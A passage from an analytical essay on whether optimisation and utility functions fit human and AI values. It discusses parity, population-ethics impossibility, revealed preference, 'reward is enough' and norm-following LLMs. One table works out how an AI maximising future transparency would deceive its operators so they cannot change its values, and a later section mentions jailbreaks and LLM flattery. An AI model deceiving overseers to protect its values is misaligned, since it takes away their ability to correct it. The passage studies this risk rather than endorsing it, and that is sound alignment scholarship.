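These are good reasons to distrust an optimum, but they apply to people as much as to AI, because anyone who plans has to leave things out. To show that optimising is the wrong method, a critic would need a method that works better given the same ignorance. Carissimo and Korecki point to biological evolution and economies, which produce useful results without a fixed ranking of a fixed set of options, but they only suggest that these might inspire new methods.

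### The complete ranking

Even with a complete list, an optimiser has to compare every pair of things on it. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every comparison. In her example, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better than the other. Chang uses a *small-improvement test* to check whether they are equally good. She imagines making the tea slightly more fragrant, and so slightly better. If the coffee and the original tea both had a utility of 5, the improved tea would have slightly more than 5 and would be better than the coffee. If the drinker still doesn't find it better than the coffee, the original drinks were not equally good.

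Chang denies that the drinks are incomparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that leads from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small improvement made a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and since neither is better and they are not equal, she adds a fourth relation, *parity*.

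The most doubtful premise of Chang's argument is that the improved tea really is no better than the coffee. The drinker may just be unsure which she likes more. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that cases like this have no definite answer, which is John Broome's view. A small improvement need not settle an uncertain or vague comparison either, so the test gives the same result on all three accounts. But the accounts have different consequences for optimisation, because a drinker who is merely unsure could have a complete ranking that she doesn't fully know.

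An example from Carissimo and Korecki shows how easy it is to confuse not ranking options with ranking them equally. A customer can afford ten apples, or five apples and five oranges, or one apple and nine oranges, and he does not compare apples with oranges. From any of these bundles, he can get more of one fruit only by giving up some of the other, so all three are *Pareto optimal*. Carissimo and Korecki call him indifferent between them. Suppose the grocer then adds a free apple to the bundle of five and five. If he were indifferent between the original bundles, he would now prefer six apples and five oranges to one apple and nine oranges, but a man who doesn't compare the two fruits has no reason to. Their main point, that optimisation leaves him with several options and no way to choose among them, still holds and may even be stronger.

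Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the point to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). *Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. Much of the work on it equates those values with preferences, and aims for an AI that satisfies people's preferences as fully as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that a utility function cannot represent values that people are unable to weigh on one scale. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They propose instead that an AI be aligned with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

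This argument is about human values and what developers should aim for, and it doesn't rule out building an AI with a complete ranking. Agreed standards may not avoid the difficulty, because an assistant's duties to be honest and to be kind can conflict, and the negotiators will then still have to compare the two.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes a mathematical route. Philosophers who study the ethics of population size have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. One such theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations like these, where a welfare of 100 is very high and anything from 1 to 3 is very low but positive:

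| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| Happy | some number of people at 100 |
| Mixed | the same number of people at 101, plus a great many others at 1 |
| Equal | as many people as in Mixed, all at 2 |
| Improved | as many people as in Equal, all at 3 |

Mixed is at least as good as Happy, because making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse. Equal is at least as good as Mixed, because equality and the gain for the group at the bottom make up for the loss to those at the top, if the group at the bottom is large enough. Improved is better than Equal, because everyone in it is better off. But Happy is at least as good as Improved, according to the principle that some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low welfare. Together, these comparisons imply that Happy is better than itself.

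Eckersley concludes that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as one that helps to allocate medical care, should not have an objective function in the strict sense. Learning the function from people does not help, because supervisors who hold all four principles will rank the outcomes in a circle. Eckersley suggests a *partial order*, which leaves some comparisons undecided, and at least two comparisons in any such circle must be left that way. If we drop only the comparison between Happy and Improved, we still have Improved better than Equal, Equal at least as good as Mixed, and Mixed at least as good as Happy. Improved is then better than Happy, so the comparison is decided after all.

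Eckersley also suggests giving the system probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. This departs less from optimisation than a partial order does, because the system is uncertain which ranking is correct, but each candidate ranking still covers every outcome.

The theorem is about rankings, so it applies to people and to both present and future AI. But the conclusion about AI depends on keeping all four principles, and philosophers often respond to such theorems by giving one up. Some accept, for instance, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. Yet a system that helps allocate medical care has to recommend something. For undecided cases, Eckersley suggests options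 that include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, but admits that none is ideal.

### Values that change through acting

Some critics think that even a complete ranking would not be enough, because people's values change as they act on them. Carissimo and Korecki describe something similar in the SAT, the American college admission test. Students know that the test ranks them, so they practise its format or cheat, which changes the set M. Some can also afford tutors, so the test starts to select partly for wealth. Carissimo and Korecki count this as a change in f, though one might equally say that f has stayed the same and no longer measures what its users care about. They limit their claim to living and social systems, whoever does the optimising, since looking for the lowest point of a mathematical function does not change the function. The claim also depends on the reactions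 being hard to foresee, because a planner who could predict them could include them in the model.

*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, goes much further. It argues that rational people do not have goals and that rational AIs should not either. On its account, people instead fit their actions to *practices* such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, and actions that meet its standards well tend to lead to more actions that do. The essay sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty promotes honesty honestly.

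The main example is how mathematicians judge mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best work satisfies criteria such as elegance and rigour and also belongs to a larger story, because it builds on earlier results and leads to new ones. Mathematicians can sense that a piece of work is "on to something" without being able to define what they sense.

One could split mathematical practice into a goal, such as producing as many strong theorems and elegant proofs as possible, and a theory about how to achieve it. The Gradient's essay calls this split artificial. Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one way tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways, which he takes as a hint that a single quality may lie behind them all. He adds that what counts as good work depends on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating it. If so,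 nobody could write down the final standard in advance, because doing the work helps to settle what it is.

This depends on the essay's *material efficacy condition*, which requires that, in ordinary circumstances, doing the best mathematics is also roughly the most useful way to help the future of mathematics by doing mathematics. A footnote gives an exception in which a billionaire promises mathematics $100 billion if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would then help mathematics more than a fine theorem would.

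For virtues such as kindness, which can apply to anything one does, The Gradient's essay sketches a decision rule. The agent adds two scores, one for the kindness of the action itself and one for the total kindness it expects of its future actions, and the second score has a lower maximum. If the maximums are 10 and 3, a cruel act that would secure the greatest possible kindness later scores 0 + 3 = 3, and a perfectly kind act with no further benefit scores 10. A slightly less kind act that greatly increases future kindness scores 9 + 3 = 12 and beats both. So the agent will give up a little kindness now for more later, but it will not be cruel to get it.

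This is still a sum to maximise, and the essay's notes concede that a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one, can represent such an agent. Unlike in ordinary goal pursuit, the score depends more on how the agent acts than on what results. The idea of kindness can also develop. An appendix outlines a hypothetical process of training an AI on ratings of a quality like kindness, using the trained AI to produce ratings that human experts judge to be better, and repeating.

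The essay is about both people and AI that somebody might build, and it suggests that such values may come naturally to machines as well. One may doubt how often the material efficacy condition holds. It is plausible for mathematics. For kindness, an agent would almost always need an option that is both very kind and very good at spreading kindness, and the essay offers no systematic evidence that it would have one. It can also be hard to tell where a practice ends. Is a mathematician doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office? Is an AI doing mathematics when it acquires more computing power? The essay treats these as real and complicated questions.

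Heylighen explains the origin of values through biology. Organisms need a constant supply of energy and materials to rebuild themselves, and they evolved many mechanisms for telling what helps from what harms. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these *vicarious selectors*, because they reject a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the animal that takes it. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Humans have further selectors, such as learned associations, beliefs and social norms, and can reflect on them to set new goals. Heylighen holds that nothing adds these up into a single utility. For example, we eat without restraint when we are hungry, then remember that we wanted to lose weight once we are less hungry.

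Heylighen also argues that no AI could work with a realistic utility function, because it would require too much computation. With about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns, a game of chess can unfold in 30^60 ways, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that had to check every sequence of events against its goal before acting would never act.

But chess is an awkward example for this argument. Chess programs have a fixed objective, winning, and have been beating world champions since the 1990s. They examine a minute fraction of the possible games and rely on rough estimates of how good a position is. There are too many possible games for an exhaustive search, but an agent can pursue a fixed goal without one. Heylighen knows about such shortcuts and objects that they tend to work only for a particular type of problem. That claim is weaker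 and more plausible than the claim that the utility function is uncomputable.

The dieter example does not quite show that acting changes values, either. Her values might be fixed but depend on how hungry she is. A better example would be someone who is in the same situation as before, with the same hunger and the same food in front of her, but now prefers something different because of what she has done in the meantime, as might happen when she acquires a taste.

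According to Heylighen, LLMs have no values of their own, because they do not have to maintain their own existence. They have absorbed a large and inconsistent collection of human values from text, and Heylighen thinks no single utility function could capture it. But an LLM's parameters do not change while people use it. Earlier parts of a conversation can influence what the model writes later in it, and this influence lasts only while the record is kept. So a deployed LLM may lack a complete ranking and still have values that its actions do not change beyond a single conversation.

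### Goals that the agent makes for itself

*Subjective functions* tries to account for changing goals without giving up objective functions. It describes a reinforcement learning agent with two levels. At the lower level, the agent has a goal, which is a particular state of the world, and receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 otherwise. At the upper level, it chooses the goal.

The paper proposes that the agent choose goals that will turn out better than it expects. Write $V_g$ for the discounted reward that the agent would really get from pursuing goal g, and $\hat{V}_g$ for its current estimate of that reward. The agent looks for a goal with a high *expected prediction error*:

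$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

Suppose the goal is the exit of a maze, the agent takes three steps to get there, the run ends when it arrives, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value is then 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent at first estimates the value at 0.2, its expected prediction error is 0.529, so it is drawn to the exit. With practice its estimate rises to 0.729, the error falls to zero, and it is no longer drawn there. A goal that the agent has no chance of reaching has a true value of 0, so it produces no positive prediction error either. The agent therefore keeps moving on to things that it cannot yet do but could learn. An agent that only maximised value would return to the exit as often as it could.

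Some evidence suggests that people choose goals in a similar way. In one experiment that the paper describes, researchers took four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a high one.

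*Subjective functions* offers a theory of human goals and a proposal for future AI, but not yet a practical algorithm. Its assumption that the agent can predict how much it is underestimating a goal is a little odd, because an agent that could do this well could simply correct the estimate. The paper deals with this by assuming that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent chooses.

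The paper also grants that one can rewrite the two levels as a single ordinary decision process by counting the agent's internal condition as part of the state of the world. The agent's goals change as it learns, but its rule for choosing them does not, and it can only choose from states already in the model. This agent could take up B as a goal and drop it once B no longer surprised it. It could not come to care about some aspect of B, as the woman did, unless the description of the states included that aspect from the start.

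## Does the redescription answer these critics?

The defender can write down a utility function for every case the critics describe, so that the cook who smells gas, the drinker who ranks neither coffee nor tea above the other, and the mathematician whose standards shift with the field all maximise something. But the critics objected to three requirements of optimisation: a complete list of what can matter, a complete ranking, and fixed values. A function that fits each case may answer none of these objections.

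### Who has the list?

A utility function over histories assigns a number to every possible history, so defining one requires specifying the full set of histories. A short rule can do this without listing them. For example, if there are ten possible observations and ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, the histories are all the sequences of twenty observation-action pairs, of which there are 100^20, or 10^40.

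The woman at the machine could have used the same rule. She knew when she sat down that her afternoon would consist of some series of sights, sounds and button presses, so the defender may say that her list was complete all along. But that list told her no more about what she would come to value than knowing that next year's favourite book will be some arrangement of letters tells her what will move her in it. The critics were talking about the features the cook treats as relevant, which are the columns of her table. The theorist's list includes a history in which she smells gas and turns off the stove, and another in which she smells gas and goes on cracking eggs. Nothing in the list marks the gas as important until somebody who knows what she would do assigns utilities to the histories.

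Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave a landowner everything above the land, to an indefinite height. When the invention of aeroplanes raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the decision makes sense because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. To see that, one has to know why people cared about owning the air above their land. A utility function fitted to choices from before the aeroplane assigns a value to owning the sky but doesn't include the reasons people valued it, so it gives no guidance about flights. A function over whole histories can rank the 1946 decision first, but only because the person who builds it already knows the decision.

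The defender has still refuted the possible objection that no utility function could describe behaviour in a large world. But this does not refute the claim that agents start out without a complete list of what matters.

### Coffee, tea and the missing verdict

Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so once the defender assigns utilities to the coffee and the tea, the drinker must either prefer one or be indifferent. If she takes the coffee, the point-per-match function represents her as strictly preferring it, and the constant function represents her as indifferent. Chang claimed that neither is true of her, and her choice of coffee cannot refute this, because both functions fit it.

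We learn more by asking which drinks she would be content to take. The philosopher Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, distinguishes the *greatest* options on a menu, which are at least as good as every other option, from the *maximal* options, which no other option is better than. The greatest and maximal options are the same if the ranking is complete. Suppose the drinker ranks the more fragrant tea above the plain tea, but ranks neither of them against coffee.

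| Menu | Greatest | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, plain tea | none | coffee, plain tea |
| coffee, plain tea, fragrant tea | none | coffee, fragrant tea |

If she is content with any maximal drink, coffee is acceptable on both menus, but plain tea is acceptable only on the shorter one. Assigning one number to each drink cannot produce this pattern. If coffee and plain tea are both best on the shorter menu, their numbers are equal, so on the longer menu either both are best or neither is. Someone with vague or uncertain preferences might show the same pattern, so it does not prove parity, but it does rule out a complete ranking of the three drinks.

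The defender can fit the pattern by splitting an outcome, so that "plain tea when there was fragrant tea" gets a lower number than "plain tea when there was no fragrant tea". Anyone who took these numbers as facts about the drinker would conclude that adding fragrant tea made plain tea worse than coffee for her. The drinker would say that plain tea compared with coffee just as it had before, and that she rejected it because there was a better tea.

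### One function for a whole life

Suppose the woman presses *a* on Monday, comes to care about B during the week, and presses *b* on Friday. The defender's function ranks that whole history first and stays the same all week, although the critic would say her values changed.

Her behaviour does little to identify this function while she is still alive. If she keeps the machine on and presses one of the three letters each day for thirty days, she can produce 3^30 (about 206 trillion) sequences. About 69 trillion are still open to her after the first day, and three are still open on the last morning. Each open sequence ranks first under some function that fits what she has done so far.

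To test whether the function already existed on Monday, we could offer the woman the chance that day to pay a small fee to make sure that *b* will still work on Friday. Someone who already ranked Friday's *b* first might well pay. She sees no reason to and declines, and the defender adds a point to the function for declining. The offer would be a good test of a particular function written down beforehand, but it cannot test the claim that some function exists.

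Sotala complains that the utility model treats preferences as black boxes. In the model, a preference is whatever turns the state of the agent and the state of the world into a choice, and the model doesn't describe how the agent's state develops. So it cannot help predict how a person's values might change. It also doesn't distinguish a change of mind after careful thought from one after a blow to the head.

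### "Promote x x-ingly" as a formula

The decision rule in The Gradient's essay appeared earlier in a post called *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, which states it as a sum of two utility functions. The post is about a *shard*, meaning a part of a trained agent's decision-making that pushes towards one value, x. In symbols, the shard's expected utility for an action a is

$$U_x(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

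Here x(a) is a rating of how x-like the action is, and X is the total rating of the agent's future actions. Both f and g have upper limits, and g's is lower.

Let x be transparency, with ratings from 0 to 10. Let f(r) = r and g(X) = 3X/(X + 100), which gets close to 3 but never reaches it. An AI then has these options:

| Action | Transparency now | Expected future total | Two-part score | Lifetime total |
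|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer its operators fully | 10 | 300 | 12.25 | 310 |
| answer a little less fully and set up a public log | 9.5 | 1,500 | 12.31 | 1,509.5 |
| deceive its operators so that they cannot change its values | 0 | 30,000 | 2.99 | 30,000 |

An AI that maximised its lifetime total would deceive. The post warns of this danger, because an AI that values its own transparency in the ordinary goal-directed way has a reason to seize power in case people try to modify that value. With the two-part score, the AI sets up the log, and no future total, however large, could make deception the best choice.

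So the formula describes an agent that cares about future transparency but will not lie to get it, which is much of what the critics want. Saying that an agent fits the formula is also a substantive claim, provided that "transparency" has a settled meaning, because we could refute it by showing that the agent lied to increase transparency later.

If x can be anything, the formula is empty, because every policy fits it when x(a) is 1 for actions that match the agent's policy and 0 otherwise. Shah's twitching robot, for example, would count as promoting twitching twitchingly. A commenter on the post called the idea "meaningless, or tautological", which is a fair complaint about the formula alone. The post's author replied by pointing to a further condition, that x must be *self-promoting*, meaning that more x-like actions now must reliably lead to more x-like actions later.

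The post explains why this restricts x. Rewarding x-like actions has to make the agent behave x-ly in new situations, which requires a pattern that it can pick up. A randomly generated policy has no such pattern. X-like actions also have to create opportunities for more of them. Someone who dreams of great acting could become President of the United States and use the fame to attract famous directors. Or they could start at a regional theatre, act well, and be invited to work with better and better directors. Only the theatre career depends on good acting leading to chances for better acting.

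The formula leaves out how x develops. The Gradient's essay holds that doing mathematics helps to settle what good mathematics is, but here x is a rating that comes from outside. We could let the rating change with the state of the field, but the formula would not distinguish improvements from corruptions. If the woman at the machine followed such a formula, her discovery about B would appear as a new x, with no account of where it came from. Because the formula adds two numbers, it also ranks every pair of actions, whether or not a practitioner would.

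The post says that the formula describes the shard's behaviour, and that the agent need not represent the formula or the ratings anywhere. A footnote grants that one can rewrite any policy as a utility function, so there is no proper formal line between agents that pursue consequences and agents that do not. The post instead contrasts functions that add up separate pieces of value, like the lifetime total, with functions of some other shape. The critic and the defender both accept that some function fits, but the critic also makes a claim about the function's shape, which the existence of a fit does not settle.

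### Fitting a choice and explaining it

A utility function fits a choice if the choice is best according to that function. It explains the choice if something in the agent serves as the function, so that the agent would have chosen differently if that thing had been different.

Sotala mentions an experiment that shows how much a fitted utility function can differ from what someone wants. Researchers show young children a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and tell them they will get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand the rule, and so get two. A function over numbers of treats fits this behaviour only if two treats are at least as good as five. It seems far more likely that the children want five and cannot yet stop themselves pointing at what they want. Someone who relied on the fitted function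 would have no reason to expect a child to take the five treats when allowed to grab either tray.

Economists had argued about this for decades. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen attacked the practice of giving each person one preference ordering and using it for everything. In a passage highlighted by the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says this ordering is supposed to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up what they think should be done and describe what they choose. A person with one such ordering might never choose inconsistently, but Sen thought that anyone with no use for distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

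A nurse might stay after her shift with a frightened patient. Her choice ranks staying above going home, though she may be more comfortable at home. Perhaps she enjoys the patient's company, thinks she ought to stay, or has noticed her supervisor watching. A utility function that assigns 1 to staying and 0 to leaving fits her choice in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what she will do next week, when the supervisor is on holiday. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen also argued that saying behaviour reveals a ranking assumes some inner state for it to reveal.

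In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) describes a continuing dispute between two readings of the theory. On the *mentalistic* reading, which philosophers tend to favour, utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real. On the *behaviouristic* reading, which is common among economists, they merely represent an agent's preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing what agents do, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they ought to choose.

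*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends the mentalistic reading as good science against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 case for "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that the content of an economic theory lies entirely in what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List also object to the "maximization dogma", the idea that a theory of economic behaviour should always describe someone as maximising something. They argue that research should settle whether maximisation gives the best explanation, since there are rival theories, such as Herbert Simon's theory that people settle for options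 that are good enough.

Dietrich and List also distinguish a theory that is *empirically adequate*, meaning it gets the observable facts right, from one that is also true about the unobservable facts. The defender's function is empirically adequate because it contains a copy of the behaviour. But the same function can fit both the wired machine and the planning machine, so we need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what happens when someone swaps the cables or what we find inside the case.

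Some philosophers side with the economists. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should interpret preferences behaviourally. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues against Dietrich and List that some mentalist hypotheses, those that define mental states by what they do, are hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. But Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent philosophical defences of revealed preference.

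Defenders of the redescription reply gain little even if the behaviourists are right. An economist who thinks that utilities only summarise choices still uses a shopper's past purchases to predict what she will buy when prices change. That works only if the same goods appear in many choices and the utility function contains far fewer numbers than there are choices to predict. The point-per-match function does not meet the second condition, so it cannot be used to make such predictions.

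A similar problem arises when people want a machine to behave morally. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) compare someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes. Both make the same donation, but only the first does so for the right reason. A reward function over donations gives both the same reward, and Knoks and Slavkovik call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative justification for what an AI does.

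Moral philosophers have their own redescription, *consequentialising*, which rewrites a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which we must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The rewritten theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes in which they do not, and so gives the same verdicts for a different reason. One can equally "Kantianise" utilitarianism, by declaring that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, so the rewriting is no evidence for either theory. Brown shows that consequentialising also has limits. If everyone must maximise one complete ranking of possible worlds, it cannot reproduce theories that give different people different aims, theories on which every available act can be wrong, or theories that accept whatever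 is good enough. A complete ranking of finitely many worlds always puts at least one of them at the top, so it can never make every available act wrong. Ruling out the other two kinds of theory depends on letting the same world appear in different choices, and Brown admits that the limit on theories that give people different aims may disappear if we count only choices that people could really face.

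### What does the defender give up?

If some utility function fits whatever an agent does, then finding one is no evidence about the agent. Suppose we are 30 per cent confident that a sealed machine is the planning machine and 70 per cent confident that it is the wired one. A fitting function is certain to exist in either case, so after someone shows us one, our confidence that the machine plans should be

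$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3$$

which is where we started. The same calculation applies to whether the woman had a goal before she sat down, and to whether the drinker has a complete ranking. So the defender who relies on the redescription has to grant that it gives no evidence of a goal fixed in advance, of a complete ranking or of any mechanism that optimises.

Restricting the outcomes changes this, because a machine choosing at random between ten outcomes, two at a time, has about a one in ten million chance of matching a ranking. A match across all 45 pairs would therefore be excellent evidence that the machine does not choose at random. But we still would not know whether the machine compares the outcomes or looks up its answers in a table that somebody else prepared.

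### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

The redescription is also a problem for some critics. If every deterministic policy is optimal under some utility function, then the fact that a system is an optimiser does not by itself show that it is incapable of a particular behaviour.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems based on optimisation cannot respond to norms. A norm in this sense, such as "do not assert things without enough evidence", is more than a rule such as "do not output this phrase", because it applies in situations that no list of rules covers. Sarma mainly targets LLMs trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their preferences, and further training adjusts the LLM to produce answers with higher scores.

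Sarma holds that a system governed by norms needs two capacities. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain justifies crossing them. It must also stop when such a boundary is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma's example is an aircraft in a storm whose instruments contradict one another. The autopilot keeps optimising with meaningless inputs, while a human pilot feels alarm and breaks off.

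According to Sarma, optimisation rules out both capacities. If accuracy adds 100 to the score and user satisfaction adds 10, the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so brings 101 units of satisfaction. The system also cannot really stop, because it always produces whatever scores highest, and a heavy penalty only sends it to the next-best path.

These do not hold as claims about behaviour. The trade requires that satisfaction can reach 101. If it can add at most 50, an inaccurate answer scores at most 50 and an accurate one at least 100, so the system never knowingly gives up accuracy. This cap is the same device as the tighter limit in "promote x x-ingly". It works less well when the system is uncertain. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being accurate and full marks for satisfaction has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 50 = 110, which beats the 100 for an answer that is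 certain to be accurate but gives no satisfaction.

Making the penalty infinite does not solve this neatly. Philosophers sometimes express an absolute ban this way. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, for example, describes a ban on lying rewritten as an infinite disvalue on one's own lies. Sarma calls infinite penalties mathematically unstable, and this criticism has some merit. If every option carries even a small chance of a lie, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent has no way to choose between them.

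The point-per-match function avoids these difficulties. In every situation, it gives a point for doing what the ideal pilot would do, including accepting a small risk or breaking off. An agent that maximises its total points flies exactly as the pilot does. Stopping is one of its possible actions and sometimes has the highest score, just as "allow shutdown" sometimes does for the little machine.

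Sarma has a good answer to this, that the claim concerns mechanism and not behaviour. A courtroom recording and a witness may both produce the words "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. Similarly, the pilot stops, but not because stopping scored higher than continuing. Sarma therefore distinguishes behavioural optimisation, which people do whenever they pursue money or status, from *constitutive optimisation*, in which maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output. Sarma even accepts the premise of the vacuity objection, that active inference, a theory on which the brain acts to minimise a measure of surprise, can redescribe any behaviour, including self-sacrifice. Sarma takes this to show only that optimisation is a flexible language for describing things, which cannot establish what architecture a norm-follower needs.

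This defeats the redescription reply, because a utility function can fit the pilot's choices without making the pilot a constitutive optimiser. But Sarma must now also show that LLMs are constitutive optimisers, which is doubtful.

Training adjusts a network to raise a reward, but the trained network usually computes no reward when it answers a question. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a program picks a likely one. Sarma distinguishes what was selected for from what is computed in human beings, but not in networks. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it produced brains that carry out useful routines rather than calculate how to reproduce, and Sarma thinks such a brain can contain a real alarm. Similarly, training selected a network's parameters for reward but may have produced a collection of routines, some of which might detect a boundary and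 stop an answer.

Sarma replies that anything of this kind inside a network still ends up as a number used to choose the next word. This reply seems hasty. A program could check its instruments and halt if they disagree, without scoring anything. We could then add a last step that gives 1 to whatever the program has decided and 0 to every other option, and outputs the option with the highest score. The new program always picks the maximum, but it halts for the same reason as before. So a maximising step at the end does not show that a system weighs its boundaries against other things. To tell whether it does, we would have to know how the scores were produced.

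The failures that Sarma cites do not settle this either. They include flattering users, inventing facts, and giving reasoning that does not match the conclusion. Sarma regards them as unavoidable results of optimisation and as evidence that the alarm is missing. But people also flatter and make things up, and Sarma counts that as a failure to use a capacity they still have. The diagnosis differs because of what Sarma already believes about the architecture. Sarma also treats "jailbreaks", prompts that talk a model out of a refusal, as proof that the model's boundary was only a heavily weighted preference. But a confidence trickster can talk a bank clerk into breaking a rule that the clerk sincerely accepts.

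Sarma allows that it is an open empirical question whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components has a genuine alarm among them. The same question seems to be open for trained networks. To answer it, researchers would have to find the mechanism that produces a refusal inside a particular network, then test whether that mechanism responds to the boundary itself or to the size of the gain from crossing it.

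## Is the claim that intelligence is reward maximisation empty or false?

Reinforcement learning researchers can state the claim that an AI is an optimiser unusually exactly, because they can write down what the agent is supposed to maximise. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that we can express any goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards.

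"Reward is enough", the 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, claims that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour with most or all of the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence. In one of its examples, a kitchen robot maximises cleanliness. To do this well, it needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find utensils, language to predict mess from what people say, and social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess. Silver and his colleagues infer that maximising cleanliness would produce all these abilities.

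Either claim could be true without the other. A reward of 1 for proving a famous conjecture expresses that goal perfectly, but a learner that never finds a proof never gets the reward, so it learns nothing from it. An agent rewarded only for staying fed in a complicated world might become highly intelligent, even if no reward function can express how someone feels about justice and mercy.

### Can the same claim be empty and false?

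Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the thesis of "Reward is enough" is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". "Reward is enough" defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measures success at achieving them by reward. Explaining intelligence by reward maximisation is then like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, as a character in a Molière play does.

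Roitblat compares the thesis to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of language. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner assumed they had been rewarded in the past for saying so in response to some feature of the painting. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the person could equally have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and Skinner would have assumed a past reward for that too. The same objection applies to the defender who gave the highest number to whichever letter the woman pressed.

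Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the thesis is false for much intelligent activity. Typical innovators can expect little or no reward, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Typical criminals earn less over their lives than they could have earned lawfully. A defender could count a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward. Glukhov answers that we could not then say what innovators maximise, or how they know they are maximising it.

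No behaviour can show an empty claim to be false, so if both complaints are right, they are about different claims. The thesis is loose enough to be read in different ways. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, presents it as the hypothesis that reward maximisation may be enough to *understand* intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, take it to mean that reward maximisation can *underpin* all intelligence, natural and artificial.

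Silver and his co-authors could mean that an agent trained to maximise a simple reward, chosen in advance, would become intelligent if its environment were rich enough. This claim is neither empty nor obviously false. Roitblat is right that their thesis is nearly meaningless if it means that every intelligent behaviour maximises some reward. Glukhov has evidence against the claim that people maximise their income, but Silver and his co-authors need not believe that people do.

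Glukhov's innovators are not evidence against the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. It could be enough without being necessary, and people may have become intelligent in some other way. Glukhov also objects that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. That is a strong reason not to build it, but the robot would need perception and planning to do this, so the example does not show that maximising reward fails to produce intelligence.

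Roitblat's better argument against this version is that reward can only select among the actions available to a system. AlphaZero learned to play go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, but its designers had supplied the rules, a method for searching through moves, and a network that turned board positions into move probabilities. It could not have discovered that it was playing a game, or tried anything except a legal move. How far this limits other systems depends on what they can do. A system that writes computer programs has a far wider choice of actions than one that plays go.

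Even this version would be easier to confirm than to refute. If an agent failed to become intelligent, the defender could say that the environment was too simple or the training too short. The defender would have to specify the reward, environment, learning algorithm and amount of training in advance for a test to have a fair chance of refuting the thesis.

### A reward for any rule

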